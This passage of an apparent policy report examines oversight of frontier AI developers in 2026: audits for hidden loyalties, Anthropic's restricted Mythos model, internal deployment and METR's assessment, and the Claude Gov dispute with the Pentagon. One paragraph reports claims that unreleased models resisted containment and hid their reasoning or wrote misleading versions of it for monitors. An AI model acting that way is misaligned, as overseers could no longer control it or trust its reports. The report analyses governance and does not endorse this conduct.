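This complicates the lesson of the 2025 exercise. Outsiders with ordinary access can find a lot through wide and patient questioning, so it is still worth trying. But an auditor can't know in advance whether a given model is one of the easy ones. Each of these models also had something to find, whereas an auditor of a real system must be able to say with some confidence that it has no hidden loyalty, and no exercise of this kind can yet support that conclusion.

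Outside auditors would therefore need the weights, the training data, the standing instructions and enough computing power to ask a great many questions. They would have to confirm that the model they examined is the one the developer runs, including any version reserved for its executives. The developer's leaders should not be able to dismiss them, and someone who receives their findings must be able to withdraw the model. Convovo's researchers had none of this when they studied Grok shortly before an election. They had about as much access as the team that failed in 2025, and could not read all of the text that went into the model.

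## Mythos and other models kept inside the developer

Researchers could study Grok because anyone could question it. Outsiders can't question a model that its developer keeps internal, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their strongest models internal. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to organisations it had chosen.

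### What Mythos could do

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, because of its skill at breaking into computers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had within a few weeks found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

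Mythos did nearly all of this without human guidance. Attacking a well-defended system used to require rare specialists, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the plan. Someone with unrestricted use of Mythos would need fewer of these specialists, and for some targets perhaps none.

Anthropic gave details only of flaws that the software makers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that would let it prove later what it had known. In the meantime, a limited number of people knew about a large number of unfixed flaws in software that nearly everyone uses.

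### Who received it

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard about it. The US National Security Agency was among the early users, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

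Anthropic chose the partners itself and did not name the people who decided. It said it chose them because their systems made up a very large part of what attackers could target. It offered up to $100 million in free use, for defensive work only.

Later in April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House objected (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Officials worried about security and thought Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more users. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was still discussing additional parties with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

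In June, Anthropic went well beyond the disputed plan. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access instead of waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still judges the applications.

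Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cyberattacks and biology. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, so the safeguards make little difference to an ordinary user. The main difference between the public and a vetted organisation is therefore what each is permitted to do with the model. Anthropic's staff also have access to newer and stronger models, which neither group can use.

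By default, Anthropic keeps what customers type into Mythos for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, but customers cannot see what Anthropic's staff do with the same model. Partners such as Google and Microsoft know what Mythos can do, and their experts might recognise an attack that used it, but they have no power to withdraw access from anyone at Anthropic.

### The case for withholding it, and the price

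There were good reasons to hold Mythos back. In June Anthropic said that no developer that it knew of, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might take fewer precautions. A head start gave defenders time to repair their software before that happened. The repairs also offer some protection against Anthropic itself, because its executives can't exploit flaws that have been fixed. Limiting the number of users also leaves fewer ways for a model to leak. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group of unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos.

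The drawback was that a private company decided who could defend themselves first. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced security tools, but after the June expansion only about 200 organisations had Mythos. A small hospital or a poor country's tax office depended on its suppliers having access and passing on the repairs. Repairs were slow even for organisations with access. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's early weeks, and Anthropic said that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

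Releasing the model to everyone would have been a poor remedy, since criminals would have had it along with the hospitals. Sharing the choice of partners is easier than sharing the model. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best place for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could keep the model from the public without leaving one developer to decide who gets access.

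### The stronger models behind the public ones

Mythos was unusual because Anthropic told the public about it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies now have models "far more powerful" than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

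OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security.

Axios did not name its sources, and people frightened by a model may overrate it. But some of what unreleased models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude unavailable outside the company, and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

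Some insiders favour keeping the best models inside the developer permanently and selling products built with them. A drug company might then buy a list of promising molecules without using the model that generated them. Customers would benefit from the model's capability and the developer would earn money, but only the developer's staff could find out what else the model could do.

The gap is wider than a comparison of models suggests, because developers can also run a model on a far larger scale than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose offhand estimate was that developers can use something like 10,000 times as much computing power. Even a 100-fold difference would let a developer attempt things that a customer with the same model could not.

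### METR's estimate

The most careful outside look at these internal models came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data about their training and staff surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

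Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of their evidence was an index combining many tests, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR also tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October.

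Readers can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR kept the right to tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of Anthropic's safety policy and is one of the seven founders who control the Class F share, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

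METR compared the public and private versions of one Anthropic document, and the difference between them is more troubling than the redactions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a less worrying picture than Anthropic's managers had.

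Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed this threshold already. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

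### What a delay is worth when progress doubles

When research speeds up, the same delay puts staff further ahead of the public, just as it puts one company further ahead of another. If staff use each new model for six months before the public gets one as good, doubling the pace puts them ahead by what used to be a year of progress. The table multiplies two delays by the pace of progress, using the range of METR's estimates.

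| Pace compared with the old one | Value of a 3-month delay, in months of old progress | Value of a 6-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.4 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 2 times | 6 | 12 |
| 2.9 times | 8.7 | 17.4 |

If the pace is also rising, the gap grows even faster. Three months at double the old pace and then three at quadruple produce as much progress as 18 months did before.

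To keep the gap the same, the developer would have to halve the delay. But part of the delay is safety testing, which may not get any faster. A cautious developer therefore has to either accept a growing gap between its staff and everyone else or test less. Slower releases and a smaller gap are possible together only if training slows down.

If competitors speed up as well, they will match any particular model sooner. Anthropic expected its rivals to need 6 to 12 months to produce a model like Mythos, and that would shrink to 3 to 6 months. The developer would have each capability to itself for less time, even though its staff would be further ahead of the public at any given moment.

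Faster progress also makes outside reviews more out of date. METR published its opinion of the July models 16 weeks after the date the opinion covered. If Anthropic were working at double speed, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in more than seven months.

Access also becomes more valuable to the individual researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must multiply researchers' labour to double overall progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get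 harder to find, so Cotra guesses, very uncertainly, that the figure is about 10 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, though METR considered this very loose evidence.

If Cotra's guess is roughly right, an executive could marginalise a colleague without dismissing them, by removing their access to the best internal model. The colleague would then work at a tenth of the speed of everyone around them.

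### Privileged access and hidden power

The fullest early analysis of internal use is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. The paper identifies two features of internal deployment. Some people have privileged access to the system, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the company can use it for privileged work, above all AI research.

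Like Forethought, they expect the first company to automate AI research to pull ahead of the others. They add that such a company would gain less from selling its best model than from using it, so it might release less, partly to hide its progress from competitors. Governments and the public would then lose their main way of learning what AI can do, which is to try it. A few people could gain great economic and political power this way without anyone outside the company knowing there was something to oppose.

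The events of 2026 partly support this. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress has barely sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. But Anthropic announced Mythos within weeks, shared it with dozens of organisations and let METR publish the headline result. Anthropic also seems not to have confined its internal models to a handful of leaders in 2026. Brinsa notes that METR dated these models by the day they became available to most employees.

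Apollo expected competition to be a reason for secrecy, whereas Anthropic gave safety as its reason for withholding Mythos. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, because both lead to the same restriction. Stix and colleagues would therefore regulate the access itself, through written rules on who may use an internal system and for what purpose, a team to monitor its use, and an oversight board for deployment decisions. They also want developers to give selected officials a description of each system before staff start using it. However, an oversight board would not be a check in the sense used here if the chief executive appoints its members and can dismiss them.

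### What developers have to report

When Apollo published its analysis in April 2025, there were hardly any rules specifically for developers' internal use of their own models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, introduced some when it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

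The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and involves dangers such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. A chief executive who had a model quietly favour one election candidate would not create a catastrophic risk under this definition, so the developer would have nothing to report in the summary.

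The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and xAI has accepted its safety chapter. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. The report covers how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and how the safeguards differ between the versions in use. If senior staff have a version without safeguards, the company should therefore include it in the report. But the report is normally due when the company puts the model on the European market, which may never happen if the company keeps the model for internal use.

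Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to disclose, even confidentially, how many people can use a model without its safeguards, so a company could comply with both even if that number fell from 2,000 to two.

### Employees who object

Without that number, outsiders depend on employees to tell them when access narrows. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. Someone who revealed a secret political instruction might therefore be unprotected if the instruction was neither illegal nor catastrophic.

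Well-known researchers need less legal protection, because companies are desperate to keep them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described a small group of them challenging executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and criticise their employers openly on X. More than 1,000 employees of leading developers had backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his criticism.

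Employees seem to have influenced politics at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees claim some of the credit for the company's shift on regulation. OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid progress of its technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash.

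All of these matters were public, so any employee could read about them. Curi does not describe a case in which researchers reversed a decision about who could use an internal model. That week, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company with dangerous models has to punish real leaks, but the same rule could silence somebody who leaked evidence of an abuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

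The researchers' influence will last only as long as the company needs them. METR's evidence suggests that the company still needed them in October 2026, since AI was mostly helping people with research rather than replacing them. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators don't face this problem, because they don't do the research. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as an employee in October. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but could not edit its conclusions.

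METR has shown that it will disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

But METR is in these companies by invitation, and the developers that have given it access and free use of their models could stop doing so. It has mostly looked for danger from the AI. Its joint study of the four companies examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a developer, not whether a chief executive has an unmonitored account. The same access could help METR check for such accounts if its agreement with a developer covered executives' use and the logs that record it.

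METR also can't stop anything, so it is not a check on its own. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A quicker route would be to give METR a guaranteed right to show the unredacted version to Anthropic's trustees, who can replace most of the board but may not otherwise hear of a problem in time. Anthropic said the redactions were needed to keep secrets from its competitors, which is no reason to keep them from its own trustees.

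## Government versions and government access

METR can examine a developer only while the developer allows it, but a government can require access. A government can also be a customer, with its own version of a model that the public is not allowed to use. Officials who involve themselves with a developer may become a check on the people who run it, a second group able to direct its systems, or both.

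### What a government version is

The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a set of models for people who work in classified settings, which Anthropic introduced in June 2025. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that they had gone through the same safety testing as all other Claude models. They were better at handling classified material, reading intelligence documents, recognising languages and dialects, and interpreting cybersecurity data, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic also supplied Claude through Palantir, a defence software company that had built Claude into its tools on classified networks.

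The public could not tell from any of this what Claude Gov would do that ordinary Claude would not. The fullest account came out more than a year later, because Anthropic sued the government and both sides had to produce evidence. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the terms in force in January 2026.

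| | Public Claude | Claude Gov for the defence department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful use as it happens and sometimes blocks it | Gives prompts a risk score that Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything |
| Usage policy | The longer list of forbidden uses | Allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
| Uses still forbidden | Includes everything forbidden to the department | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

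The difference between commercial and government versions matters in ordinary government work too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange access that suited the agency's work.

The two remaining prohibitions existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. Government employees could therefore have Claude Gov carry out an order without anyone else's cooperation. The only technical obstacle would be a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model. Outsiders can't tell what it would refuse, because Anthropic's published constitution covers only its mainline models.

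Much less is public about the other developers' versions. In June 2026 the defence department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September soldiers were using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, Palantir's military software, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). These models presumably came with fewer conditions, because a January memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, required every AI contract to permit "any lawful use". OpenAI reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the department. Dario Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked message to Anthropic's staff.

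A government version can also be worse than the public one. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, did not let staff build AI agents. Putting a frontier model on a government network doesn't by itself give every official there much power.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

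In the autumn of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should.

Amodei had different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that better models might remove. He also feared that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and better models would add to that problem.

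Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. His technology chief, Emil Michael, had a more specific complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier during a military operation. But one who skipped the call would only have broken a contract, because Anthropic had no way to stop the software.

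Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. The company couldn't see the prompts, so it had few ways to learn about a military use except by asking a contractor.

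Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, with the designation already signed, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close".

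None of these measures made the state a check on Anthropic, because they gave officials no way to see or stop what its executives did with their own models. The dispute was over the department's freedom to direct its own copy of Claude. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply an unrestricted version, which would have let the state direct the system alongside the developer and against its will, but he did not carry out the threat.

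Competition between developers made Anthropic's refusal less effective. If Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model, any military use of one would have required its consent, and the department would have had to bargain or use compulsion. Because three other suppliers were available, the refusal instead meant several months of work for the department. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had already moved. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind. That is a sound reason to use several suppliers, but it also means that one developer's refusal can't prevent a use that another will permit.

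### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, district judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in a preliminary order on 26 March that left the department free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). Her full ruling followed on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation, and had conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also ruled that the 2010 law in that case, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, did not fit Anthropic. She thought the government's continuing interest in Mythos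 was hard to reconcile with its supposed fear of the company.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one, applying a broader law from 2018. The majority held that under this law a supplier can be a risk, even without a bad motive, if it manipulates a product in a way that denies the customer some of its functions. Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The judges replied that it shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. On free speech, they decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

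Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law targets deception and sabotage, and an openly stated restriction is neither. She pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Although the two courts reached different results, neither found that Anthropic could access an installed model. The majority in Washington was concerned with the next model, and it was right that the people who train a model partly direct it even if they never see it in use. But this is true of every supplier. Elon Musk's staff have repeatedly adjusted Grok's answers after he complained about them, and the department uses Grok. If influence through training is the danger, the department needs to test every new version from every developer. The California record shows that the department and its cloud providers already did this with Claude before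 approving it.

Both rulings still stood in late November. The department has to treat the first designation as void, but the second keeps Anthropic out of its systems. Michael said after the August ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*), and under the 2018 law he was right. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

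### The June withdrawal

The government next acted against models that Anthropic sold to everyone. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An online service can't easily tell which users are foreign, so a ban on foreign users can force it to shut down for everyone.

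A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The government was also in a quarrel with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting for safety or out of spite.

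The legal basis was doubtful as well. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review considers whether a foreigner's potential access to a model's answers could count as an export. Those answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access isn't enough. Officials might instead have put the models themselves on the list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

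Even so, this was the first time the state had acted as a check on a frontier developer in the full sense used here, by both finding out about a problem and stopping the models. The government apparently needed Amazon to tell it about the flaw, and Amazon had no power to withdraw the model itself. Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic, but its report may have affected Claude more than any shareholder vote could.

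However, the check was aimed at customers. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep using both models while everybody else waited. For 19 days, the order would have widened the gap in access between people inside the developer and people outside it. It also gave officials some power to direct the system, because they decided whether the public version ran.

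### GPT-5.6 and the 30 days before release

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had pressured OpenAI but had not issued an order like the one Anthropic received.

The state became both a check and a second party directing the system. Officials delayed a general release, as a safety regulator might, but they also helped decide who could use a frontier model while others could not. Anthropic had made the same kind of choice alone when it picked the first users of Mythos, and sharing that choice has some merit. But officials who vet customers in private can favour allies and exclude critics, and a company that hopes for government contracts has little reason to object.

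An executive order that Trump signed the same month was meant to make such arrangements more regular. It called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Just Security, the president could not have required licences without an existing law or a new one from Congress authorising it, and the courts would probably strike down any attempt.

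Lawfare's analysis nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice, as does the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The two views are compatible. A court can strike down an order only if someone challenges it, and OpenAI had agreed to a request, two weeks after seeing its main competitor lose its best products. After that example, the government may not need legal authority to get the next company to comply.

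Anthropic and OpenAI had already been letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute favors building on that arrangement and warns that any point where officials can hold up a model will become a political tool for later administrations.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release details in November, according to The Information. So the public doesn't know which officials get the models, whether they receive versions without safeguards, or whether they may use them for anything besides testing. The arrangement would add to the checks on a developer if specialists spent the 30 days looking for dangerous abilities, but it would give an intelligence agency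 exclusive access if the agency could spend that time using an unrestricted model to break into foreign or domestic networks.

Tech Policy Press warns against using the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models are covered, because further training that uses little compute can change a model's behavior without crossing the threshold. Such training could give a model a secret loyalty.

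A test before release also has two gaps that better rules about computing power wouldn't close. A developer that keeps a model for internal use may never start the 30-day period. In the earlier example of a model that favours one election candidate, the executive could edit the standing instructions the day after the testers finished. If testers caught the slant, they would report it to an administration that might be running in that election.

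### Elected officials or executives?

Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws that bind the military, but the public didn't choose Amodei or the trustees who can bring about his removal. A supplier that limits what an army may do is, to that extent, making military policy without answering to voters. Thayer (2026) makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. He argues that a department can't depend on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. In the statement announcing his refusal, Amodei accepted much of the principle, agreeing that the department makes military decisions and private companies don't.

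The argument is strong where the law is clear and somebody can enforce it. In secret programmes, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and the people affected rarely find out. For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of a 2001 law. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the details in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. An agency that used AI to run such a programme would need fewer workers, so fewer people could expose it, and a promise to stay within the law would protect the public less.

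Elected authority also extends beyond one cabinet secretary. Congress could ban or permit AI surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic's contract would not prevent it. The department also didn't need to punish Anthropic to keep control of military policy. At the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The government could have switched suppliers, as it did anyway, without applying a label that discourages the next supplier from refusing anything.

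Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot. One of their routes to sudden concentration is seizing control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion. By their definition, an extreme case would also have to irreversibly disempower most people, and nothing close to that happened here. Still, the threat to compel Anthropic came with a three-day deadline from Hegseth, which shows how quickly the first step might happen.

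A quiet agreement between officials and executives may deserve more attention than an open dispute. The public knows how Claude Gov works because Anthropic and the department fell out. OpenAI, Google and xAI had no such dispute, and outsiders know far less about what their models may do for the department. A defence secretary and a developer's chief executive are each potentially the most powerful check on the other, but when the secretary gets everything he wants from the developer, neither has a strong motive to ask what the other does with the model.

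### What courts, Congress and inspectors can see

Judges rely on the evidence the parties submit. Lin had emails, sworn statements and a four-page memo containing the government's whole rationale, and she could check them against each other. Even then, the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it held that any failure to hear Anthropic before the exclusion had done no harm, because the company got a hearing afterwards. Both cases concerned a supplier's right to sell, so neither court had to examine how soldiers or spies were using Claude. A person under secret surveillance would not know there was anything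 to sue over.

Congress has stronger powers, since it can demand documents and withhold money, but it often learns of a decision after officials have made it. The 2010 law requires the secretary to tell the relevant committees why he is excluding a supplier. Hegseth sent his letters as he signed the designation, and they did not describe any milder measures he had considered. European legislators have less power in this area because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

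Inspectors general, the investigators inside each US department, are the best placed to examine how the government actually uses a model. Claude Gov's monitoring records a risk score for prompts, so an investigator could start with the highest scores and ask who had authorised the work. But federal law lets the defence secretary halt an inquiry by the department's inspector general into intelligence matters or operational plans on national security grounds. The inspector general must then report this to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others. Inspectors general also have no general power to examine how a developer's executives use their own copy of a model.

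## Counting who can say no

Political scientists have long tried to count the people who can block a government's decisions. A president may need the consent of two legislative chambers to change a law, while a prime minister with an obedient majority may not need anyone else's consent. Political scientists developed their methods for states, but the same methods help to count more exactly who can block decisions inside a developer.

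### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before existing policy can change. A president who has to sign every law is an individual veto player. A parliamentary chamber is a collective one, and it counts as one veto player however many members it has, because a majority decides for the whole chamber.

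Suppose two parties govern together and must agree on any change to the top rate of income tax. One wants 20 per cent and the other wants 40, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to its own. The rate is now 45 per cent. The high-tax party will accept anything between 35 and 45, since those rates are all closer to 40 than 45 is. The low-tax party will accept any cut. So the two can agree on any rate between 35 and 45.

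Now a third party joins the government, and it wants 30 per cent. It would accept anything between 15 and 45, which includes every rate the other two could already agree on, so its veto blocks nothing they would have passed. Under the absorption rule, a player whose preferences lie within the range of the others' preferences does not make change harder. For the same reason, two chambers with identical majorities count as one player.

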